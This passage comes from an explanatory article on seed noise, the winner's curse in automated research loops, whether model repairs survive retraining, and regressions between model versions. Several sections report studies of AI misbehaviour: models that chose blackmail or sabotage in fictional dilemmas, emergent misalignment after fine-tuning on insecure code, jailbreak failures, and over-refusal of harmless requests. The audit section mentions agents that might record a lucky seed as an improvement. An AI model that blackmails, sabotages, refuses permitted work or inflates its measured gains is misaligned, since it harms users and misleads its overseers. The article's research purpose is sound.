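| Validation loss | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |

The seven earlier runs had a standard deviation of 0.0052 in CORE. If the five later ones were about as noisy, the 95% interval for the gain is 0.004 to 0.019. The new version achieved this gain with 8% less text. The runs apparently shared one data order, which Karpathy describes as unlucky, so the interval leaves out variation between data orders. It also applies to the 20 changes together, so several of them may do nothing or even slight harm.

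Many other reports don't include repeated runs like these. Kahn mentions that Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, let autoresearch work overnight on an internal model and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. Even without repeated runs, a reader can roughly check whether this gain was luck. Thirty-seven useless changes would produce an apparent gain of about 2.1 times the noise floor, so luck could explain the whole result only if the noise floor was near 9%. Such checks matter beyond the individual project because METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes autoresearch among the anecdotes relevant to how much AI agents are speeding up AI research.

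### How large the winner's curse is

In a real search some changes work, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. Hu and Tang estimate that part by adapting a formula from animal breeding. Suppose a team tries $K$ candidates at once. Their true effects have a standard deviation of $s$, and each measurement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $e$. The best-scoring candidate then leads the average candidate by

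$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \quad\text{of which only the fraction}\quad \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\quad\text{is real.}$$

The factor $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose the bank tries four changes with one run each, the changes' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise floor is 3.1 points. On average, the winner will appear 3.8 points better than the average candidate but will really be only 1.1 points better. With sixteen changes, the apparent lead grows to 6.5 points and the real lead to 1.9. Trying more candidates is therefore worthwhile, even though the winner's score overstates its real lead by more.

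*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) provides an example with actual retraining. Metoyer searched for extra rewards that help a reinforcement learning agent solve small grid puzzles, trying 120 candidates with each of two methods, random search and CMA-ES, which concentrates on the region where earlier candidates did well. Scores are the agent's average success rate over the course of training, and each candidate's score came from six training runs, three on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each method with ten fresh seeds per task.

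| Search method | Score during the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

With fresh seeds, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, as the winner's curse predicts, and the ranking of the two methods reversed. But the random-search finalists' scores rose, which selection can't explain. A likely reason is that some sets of seeds were easier than others. The ten candidates in a batch shared their seeds, so an easy set would raise every score in the batch, and two of the CMA-ES finalists came from the same batch. The finalists of the two methods also got different fresh seeds. Metoyer then compared the best reward from each method again, with 20 new seeds per task. The CMA-ES reward was not clearly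 better on either of these tasks, though it did beat the random-search reward on a third task that was not used in the search.

A winning method can be useful even if its score is biased upwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents retrain language models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The best result was the highest of roughly 150 methods' scores, so it is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the winner's score would be about 2.6 noise floors too high. This makes a comparison with human researchers' ideas somewhat unfair, since Chen and colleagues used three training seeds for each human idea.

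Each problem had one benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the method with the best score beat the untrained model for all ten problems. If the methods were useless and each had an even chance of looking better, this would happen about once in a thousand tries. Gains also remained on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that the improvement is real, though it is probably smaller than the winning scores suggest.

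### Acceptance rules

Requiring more evidence for small gains than for large ones can let fewer useless changes through. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave such a rule to a team of nine AI agents working on the autoresearch task. The agents measure how much the score varies between seeds and immediately accept any gain larger than that variation. They accept a smaller gain only if it holds up on a second seed.

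How much the second run helps depends on the incumbent's score. Suppose the band is two noise floors wide, a gain within the band counts as confirmed if the second run also beats the incumbent, and the incumbent's score is an ordinary draw from a single run. If a change has no effect, its two scores and the incumbent's score are three draws from the same distribution. The change passes if the incumbent's score is the lowest of the three, which happens one time in three. Gains larger than the band are accepted without a second run, and those that would have failed one add another percentage point to the pass rate.

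| Rule | A useless change passes | A gain of one noise floor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run, any gain | 50% | 76% |
| One run, with a second if the gain is inside the band | 34% | 65% |
| One run, gain must exceed two noise floors | 8% | 24% |

Testing a candidate with a second seed removes less of the luck than one might expect, because both runs are compared with the same incumbent score. If that score was too low by chance, both comparisons favor the candidate. If it was 2.5 noise floors too high by chance, the AutoScientists rule accepts fewer than one in 10,000 useless changes, but also only about one in 200 changes that would improve the score by one noise floor.

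In one test by Gao and colleagues, agents started from a champion they had found over 50 earlier experiments. In 93 more experiments, they accepted seven improvements and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. One of the seven was a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting champion, which presumably corrected the score to beat but didn't change the recipe. Ordinary autoresearch, starting from the same champion, accepted no changes in 100 experiments, and its best attempt reached 0.9783.

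Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of ideas that a team explores. Lock-in may also have contributed. If the champion's score were ordinary, 100 changes with no effect would all fail only about 1% of the time, so either most of autoresearch's changes were harmful or the champion's score was lucky. A few fresh runs of the champion would help show which.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, set a stricter standard for agents that compete to train a language model in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent has to run its training recipe eight times, and the average loss must be below a fixed target by a statistically significant margin. Averaging eight runs shrinks the noise by a factor of 2.8, so the apparent gain from 100 useless changes would be 0.9 noise floors instead of 2.5. Because the target is fixed, a record set by luck doesn't lower the loss that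 later recipes have to reach. Running every idea eight times would take a lot of compute, but an agent can screen its ideas with single runs and repeat only the promising ones.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, separate the search for improvements from the judgement of them. Their agent tunes the training of spacecraft controllers using single runs, and it is allowed to overestimate gains during the search. Afterwards, an audit measures the seed noise, retrains the best recipe with fresh seeds, and removes the agent's edits one at a time to find out which matter. On both control problems they tried, the gain exceeded the seed noise by many standard deviations.

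Being strict is not always best, though. Hu and Tang derive the threshold that gives the largest expected true gain from a single decision. If the average true effect of a proposed change is $\mu$, and the noise is independent, the team should accept a measured gain above

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $e$ is now the noise in the difference between candidate and incumbent. Suppose the bank's proposals lower the score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each recipe, $e^2$ is 2 × 3.1², or 19.2, and the threshold is 4.8 points. If the proposals had no effect on average, the threshold would be zero and keep-if-better would be the best rule. The team would accept many useless changes, but they would cost it nothing on average, while a stricter rule would throw away real gains.

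### Whole runs with prompts and agents

Much of the direct evidence on acceptance rules comes from loops that edit a prompt, or the instructions and software around an AI agent, without changing the model's weights. These loops have the same selection problem as repeated retraining, but their noise comes from the limited number of test items and random sampling of answers rather than from training.

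Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and bank enquiries and for solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the incumbent on a fixed selection set. Another 600 items, which the loop never used, measured the true accuracy. After the first rewrite, most proposals made things worse. The table gives the average amount by which the loop overstated its gain in rounds 11 to 20:

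| Items in the selection set | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 |

At the end of the runs, the selection score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256, depending on the task and model.

There were also signs of lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gain from changes that replaced an already selected incumbent was 5.2 points too high, whereas the formula for fresh test items predicts 9.7. This would be expected if the incumbent's own lucky score had made it harder to replace. Whether lock-in made the loops miss real improvements is less clear. Drawing new test items in every round did not raise the final gain, but Hu and Tang tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

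The paper then compared keep-if-better with stricter rules over whole runs. One rule used a threshold calibrated on a pilot run and ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better in true accuracy, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1. Another chose the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points lower than keep-if-better, a difference that could be due to chance. On question classification, a significance test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points behind keep-if-better with one model and 12.3 points behind with another. The stricter rules rejected some bad changes but also too many good ones.

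*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) is more favourable to strict rules. PACE compares two prompts on the same questions and skips those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new prompt is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is, and accepts the new prompt once the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row at the start are enough. A useless change has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted, however often the program checks the stake. This guarantee covers each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. It also assumes fresh questions, so it doesn't apply to a loop that reuses its test set.

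When no real improvement was available, keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would produce a very large gain. The agent found this fix under both rules. With the larger of two models, PACE then kept a 74-point accuracy gain with little variation between runs, while keep-if-better averaged a 54-point gain because later bad changes ruined some runs.

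The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A strict rule rarely misses a gain of 50 points or more, so it had little disadvantage in the planted experiment. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw, worth about 18 points, keep-if-better gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. A strict rule is most useful when improvements are rare and large, or when a bad change would do serious damage. When there are many modest improvements to find, it can lose more by rejecting good changes than it gains by blocking bad ones.

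In some loops the noise is so high that selection hardly works. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied loops that edit the written instructions of AI agents and test them on command-line tasks. Selection by a single test score picked the better of two candidate instructions from a pool of 100 only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The pool probably did contain good candidates, since the best one in a separate pool of 100 had a success rate 8.3 points above that pool's average, though part of this lead may be luck.

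Zeng and colleagues also took 16 complete runs and retested every intermediate version eight times per task. According to the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the repeated tests the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Runs that started from identical instructions also drifted apart, until their true quality had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. A loop that retrains models can drift in the same way, so two teams that start with the same recipe and follow the same procedure may end up with different recipes as well as different models.

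### Auditing the loop

The remedies only partly apply to retraining. A loop that revises prompts can remove most of its noise by using more test items, but where retrained models truly differ from one another, only more training runs will help.

An occasional audit is cheaper than making every decision reliable. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself with 16 items. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. For a loop that retrains its models, a similar audit could work as follows:

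1. Keep the seed, the test set and the scoring program out of the agent's reach, so that it can't record a new seed as an improvement.
2. Let the agent search with single runs, and treat the scores in its log as a way to choose candidates.
3. After every 100 experiments or so, train the starting recipe and the current one five times each with unused seeds, and score them on unused test items.
4. Report the difference between these averages as the gain, with its standard error.
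5. Use the average of the current recipe's new runs as the score that the next change has to beat.

The ten extra runs add 10% to the compute used for 100 experiments. The standard error of the difference is 0.63 noise floors, so if an apparent gain of 2.5 noise floors was entirely luck, the audit would usually measure a difference within about one noise floor of zero. The audit will not show which changes produced a real gain. Removing changes one at a time can identify those with large effects, but detecting a change worth half a noise floor takes about 84 runs per recipe, according to the sample-size formula. Removing small changes in groups, and testing the members of a group separately only if the score falls without it, takes far fewer runs.

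## Testing whether a repair survives retraining

Suppose the bank's newest model no longer files stolen-card reports under "general questions", and the team says it has repaired the flaw. The team could mean that this model no longer makes the mistake, or that the recipe with the 300 new messages now produces models that don't make it. Even if the first claim is true, the recipe could still produce other models that make the mistake.

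The team can check the model without further training by collecting stolen-card messages that weren't used to train or choose it, and counting its mistakes. If it sorts all 300 messages in such a set correctly, its error rate on messages of this kind is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only 5% of the time. If the model is good because of a lucky seed, that makes no difference to the customers it serves.

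For some properties, lucky training runs do produce much better models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that no small alteration changes the model's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points, and the best and worst models were 83 points apart. Models that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another, with a correlation of 0.96 in one comparison but only 0.46 in another. A team that needs one robust model could train ten, keep the best and confirm its score on new inputs.

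Checking the recipe requires more training runs, because the claim is about models that haven't been trained yet. The check matters whenever the team plans to train again, for example on next month's data, and expects its old repairs to keep working.

### How many clean reruns are enough

Suppose that under the old recipe the flaw appears in one run in three, and the team's first model happened to have it. The team adds data that does nothing and trains again. The new model is free of the flaw two times in three, so a useless repair usually looks like a success. A second clean run adds little, because two in a row still happen 44% of the time. If the flaw appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of $k$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^k$. To bring it below 5%, the team needs

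$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| How often the old recipe has the flaw | Chance that a useless repair passes one rerun | Clean reruns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 run in 3 | 67% | 8 |
| 1 run in 5 | 80% | 14 |
| 1 run in 10 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 run in 100 | 99% | 299 |

These figures apply only if the team already knows how often the flaw appeared before the repair. Usually it has to measure that rate in the same experiment. It might train 12 models with each recipe and find the flaw in four from the old recipe and none from the new one. If the repair did nothing, all four flawed models would come from the old recipe by chance 4.7% of the time. This result is about as convincing as the eight clean runs, but it takes 24 runs.

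Eight clean runs make it unlikely that the repair did nothing, but they don't show that the flaw is gone. A repair that only halved the rate, from one run in three to one in six, would still produce eight clean runs 23% of the time. To show that fewer than one run in 20 has the flaw, the team needs 59 clean runs.

One flawed rerun doesn't prove the repair is useless. A team that decides in advance to tolerate one flawed run needs 13 reruns instead of eight.

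Teams make the problem worse by looking for flaws in a model they already have. Suppose a recipe has 30 possible flaws, each of which appears independently in one run in ten. Any model will have about three of them. If the team attempts repairs that have no effect and then retrains, there is still a 73% chance that all three flaws will disappear, and about three others will appear. The team would probably conclude that its repairs had worked but had broken something else, when both changes were due to chance.

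### Why one recipe produces both kinds of model

Some flaws appear in only some runs because nothing in the training data or the test score rules them out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but have learned different solutions. The solution a run learns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

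One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns. An infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people, I, therefore grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, the data fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The full model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. More counts from the same early weeks can't distinguish between them. A program that fits the curve step by step will return one pair or the other depending on where it started.

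D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If errors on the 50,000 pixelated photographs were independent, the standard deviation would be only about 0.2 points. On copies with altered brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the seed affected robustness to pixelation much more than robustness to brightness changes.

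A similar effect appeared in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed performed alike on images from the cameras used in training, but varied more on images from a new type of camera. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, which would increase the spread by itself, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample wasn't the whole explanation.

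A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even larger difference in a language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the small final layer. On the ordinary test, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

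McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that predicts an implication whenever the words match will get every such pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If the models differed only through independent errors, the accuracies of 100 models would typically span no more than about 25 percentage points, even with only 100 test pairs.

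*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later studied the same 100 models and found that those that relied on matching words and those that took account of grammar lay in separate valleys of the loss. Small random differences, even in fine-tuning, were enough to send runs into different valleys. A team that found the word-matching flaw in one of these models might have removed it just by fine-tuning again with a new seed.

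### Agents that chose between colour and shape

Observers can also misjudge how runs differ in what they have learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Most still navigated well. A trained agent takes about four steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

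Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents differed in which colour values they used, although some appeared to have learned to seek a shape and others a colour. A digital image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red values or the green ones, and nothing in training favours either. An agent that uses the green values will head for a green line because it is green, regardless of its shape.

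To check this, they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each color, and many agents had no strong preference. Their choices between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in a separate choice between a yellow gem and a red line. This supports the explanation, but something else must also have differed between the agents.

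To look for rare behaviour, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A team would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that rare, so reruns don't protect against very rare flaws. The agents were tiny networks in a toy maze, so the experiment can't show how common such outliers are in large models.

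### Flaws that depend on the seed in language models

Large language models show a similar dependence on the seed in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure computer code and, for comparison, on secure code. They did this with two seeds and scored the models' answers to unrelated prompts from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The table gives the number of points by which the insecure version of each of the other five scored worse:

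| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The insecure version scored worse in all ten comparisons, but for three of the five models the difference was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds. The seeds may differ only in how severe the flaw is, and a significance threshold turns that difference into a yes or a no. When a flaw varies in severity, a team learns more from comparing average scores, as it would for any other change, than from counting runs without the flaw. Counting suits flaws that are clearly present or absent, such as a training run that collapses.

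Many studies of misalignment still use one seed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, with one run each, and acknowledges that its error bars omit variation between runs. Its finding that models differ widely in susceptibility may well be right, but results for individual combinations could change with a second seed.

### Refusals and the pretraining run

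Repeating only the post-training can make a repair look more dependable than it is. In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied which requests a safety-trained model wrongly answers instead of refusing. They took base models with 1 billion weights from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs for each dataset. Each base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. For every model they measured how often it failed to refuse each request, and they correlated these rates between pairs of models:

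| What the two models share besides the safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same requests. A second pretraining run on identical data changed which requests failed almost as much as switching to different data did. Even reusing the original pretraining seed raised the correlation between failure patterns only to 0.844.

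A model's overall failure rate depended more on the data. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the dataset's share. If they are right, a team that keeps its data fixed and repeats only the safety training would see about 37% of the variance it would see if it also repeated the pretraining.

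After pretraining again, a team should therefore repeat all its safety tests, including on requests the old model handled well. The largest models in the study had 1 billion weights and all came from one family, so the correlations could be quite different for a leading commercial model.

### Repairs that hold up across seeds

Many repairs do survive retraining, and when the effect is many times the noise floor, a few runs are enough to show it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, worked on models that refuse harmless requests because of an alarming word, for example in a legitimate question about computer security. Their repair adds harmless questions containing such words, with helpful answers, to the safety training. It also trains the model to make the same decision when it can't see the standard formatting around a request. They fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion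 weights three times with ordinary safety training and three times with the repair:

| Seed | Harmless requests refused, ordinary | With repair | Harmful requests handled safely, ordinary | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0% | 27.7% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 33.7% | 28.7% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 27.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Every repaired model refused fewer harmless requests than every unrepaired one. The average drop was 6.2 points, about ten times the noise floor, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 7.6. For this outcome, comparing a single run of each recipe would have correctly shown which was better.

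A single run would have been misleading about the repair's effect on safety. The repaired model scored 2.6 points lower on safety with seed 0 but 1.7 points higher with seed 2. Averaged over all three seeds, the scores with and without the repair are almost equal. The safety score combines three tests, and on one of them the repaired model did 12.4 points worse with seed 0 but 0.4 points better with seed 2. Three larger models, with one run each, also did 9 to 14 points worse on that test after the supervised version of the repair. The repair may therefore reduce safety by an amount that three seeds were too few to measure.

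Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping as a different kind of repair, ending fine-tuning before the misalignment appeared. For each of the seven runs with a significant effect, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not yet significantly worse than the secure one. Early stopping worked for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds. The last such checkpoint was step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other.

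For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A team that had settled on step 24 after the first run would have got a misaligned model from the second. The team could still reuse the procedure of testing checkpoints in every run and choosing one from before the flaw appears. Stopping all seven runs at step 8 would probably also have avoided the flaw, but some models would have learned much less of the task.

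Differences between recipes can be just as stable outside safety. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, and compared three rules for choosing the tests that graded the code. Models trained with the strictest rule consistently wrote more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits. With three seeds at each of two model sizes, results differed much more between rules than between seeds.

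### Telling bad luck from poor generalisation

When a repaired flaw comes back, chance variation in retraining may have undone the repair, or the repair may never have covered the cases that now fail. D'Amour and colleagues give a criterion for telling these apart. Models trained from the same recipe should all show the same defect if training conflicts with use in some systematic way, but they will differ if the recipe is underspecified.

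A repair that fails systematically in other situations can look like a complete success on the original test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied language models from the AI company Anthropic that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits that covered other situations.

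Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. After training on such dilemmas, it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a person facing a dilemma, lowered the rate of misbehavior in the test just as much and also improved its audit results. Those examples looked much less like the test, so the model could not do well by learning how to act in one kind of situation.

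Superficial features of the data can have a similar effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this apparent cure depended partly on how the examples looked. When the experimenters evened out surface differences in the data while keeping the meaning the same, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

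The bank can usually find out which problem it has in three steps, if it has saved the model that it considered repaired:

1. Give the saved model the messages that the new model gets wrong. If it gets them wrong too, the repair never covered them, and no retraining is needed to establish this.
2. If the saved model gets them right, train its recipe again with several new seeds. If some of those models have the flaw, the repair depends on chance.
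3. If all of them are clean, one of the changes made since then is the more likely cause. How much more likely depends on the number of reruns, as in the table of clean reruns above.

Testing the reruns on two sets of messages gives a fuller picture. One set resembles the 300 training messages, and the other describes stolen cards in quite different ways:

| Messages like the training examples | Differently worded messages | Likely explanation |
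|---|---|---|
| All runs pass | All runs fail | The repair is reliable but narrow |
| All runs pass | Some runs pass | The examples fit several rules, and chance decides which one a run learns |
| Some runs pass | Some runs pass | The repair is too weak to work in every run |
| All runs fail | All runs fail | The repair does nothing, and the original success was luck |

McCoy and colleagues' models fit the second row. In that situation, the team could keep training models until one passes, which is enough if it needs only one. To repair the recipe, it has to add information that favours the rule it wants. The bank could include messages on which the possible rules disagree, such as one that mentions a thief and a card but reports nothing stolen.

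Anthropic has tried supplying this information before fine-tuning. In a small experiment on what it calls Model Spec Midtraining, it trained two groups of models, each on documents describing a different set of values. It then gave both groups identical fine-tuning on preferences about cheese that were compatible with either set. In results averaged over four training seeds, each group expressed preferences on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, that matched its own documents.

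## Preventing a new version from breaking what worked

When the bank retrains its model to recognise stolen cards, the new version may misfile loan enquiries that the old one sorted correctly. This may not show in the overall score, because the new model may fix about as many mistakes as it introduces. Customers whose enquiries now go to the wrong department still get worse service.

### Churn and negative flips

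Churn is the share of individual outputs that change between two versions of a model. If the old and new models give the answers $h_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x_i)$ to item $i$ of $N$, then

$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\neq h_{\text{new}}(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. With $y_i$ as the correct answer, the negative flip rate is

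$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[h_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ h_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

This definition comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. A positive flip is a change from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. Churn between them can be as low as 1% if the second keeps all the first one's correct answers, and it is 19% if they never miss the same item. Churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree.

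In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two runs of the same training recipe were each right on about 90% of 10,000 test photographs but disagreed on about 10.7%, or 1,070 photographs. Replacing one model with the other could turn up to 535 correct answers into mistakes, while correcting the same number of mistakes, without changing overall accuracy. The real number is somewhat lower because both models are wrong in different ways on some of the 1,070 photographs.

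### How many flips come from the change itself

Retraining alone causes flips because many items lie near the border between two answers, and each run draws that border in a slightly different place. Suppose a fraction $p_i$ of the old recipe's runs get item $i$ right, and a fraction $q_i$ of the new recipe's runs do. For independent runs, the expected negative flip rate splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-q_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(p_i-q_i)$$

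The sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives the flips between two runs of the old recipe, and the sum of $p_i(p_i-q_i)$ gives the effect of the change. An item that both recipes get right half the time adds only to the first sum, while an item that was always right and is now always wrong adds only to the second. The second sum can be negative if the new recipe is more reliable on items the old one got right only some of the time.

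Suppose the bank tests five runs of each recipe on 10,000 messages of all kinds. On average, 4.0% of the messages go from right to wrong between two old runs, and 4.6% between an old run and a new one. Retraining accounts for about 400 of the 460 broken messages, and the 300 new training messages account for about 60. To find those 60, the bank can list the messages that all five old runs get right and all five new runs get wrong. If the change had no effect on a message, this pattern would have a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, whatever the message's success rate.

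If a team doesn't measure how many new errors retraining alone causes, it may blame an upgrade for damage that any retraining would have done. Yan and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier twice on ImageNet. The error rates were almost identical, at 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test photographs were negative flips, which the first model classified correctly and the second did not. Replacing the first model with a 50-layer network lowered the error rate to 25.85% and caused fewer negative flips, 4.89%.

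### Predicting which outputs will flip

One extra run of the old recipe can also show which answers could easily change with retraining. Prastalo and Jablonka tested this in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (May 2026), using small networks that predict properties of molecules. They trained each network ten times, each on a new random resample of the same training data. On nine datasets, two runs differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

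They then ranked the molecules by how much the predictions of only two runs disagreed. Reviewing the top 30% caught 48% to 83% of all the flips among the ten runs, depending on the dataset, whereas reviewing a random 30% would catch 30%. Ranking by all ten runs caught 58% to 100%, but this overstates how well the method works because the same runs were used both to rank the molecules and to identify the flips.

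A single model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible answers, can also help predict flips, and it doesn't require an extra training run. The most uncertain tenth of examples contained 21% to 47% of the flips, while the tenth with the most disagreement between runs contained 25% to 60%. Disagreement was better on every dataset, but only by 1 to 13 percentage points, so uncertainty is a useful substitute when a team can't do the extra run.

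Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on incomes, credit and mortgages. When they changed 5% of the training data, 73% to 85% of the predictions that flipped in their standard networks had already been unstable across reruns of the old recipe. Unstable predictions made up only about 2% to 5% of the total. The overlap was smaller when the update doubled the training data.

This method finds only the flips that retraining alone would cause. If the bank's new messages train the model to classify every message that mentions a card as a report of theft, the new model will misclassify messages that every old run got right, and rerunning the old training won't reveal these errors.

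### Regressions between language model versions

New versions of language models show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model always gave its most probable answer. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). "Lost" is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

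| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | Lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
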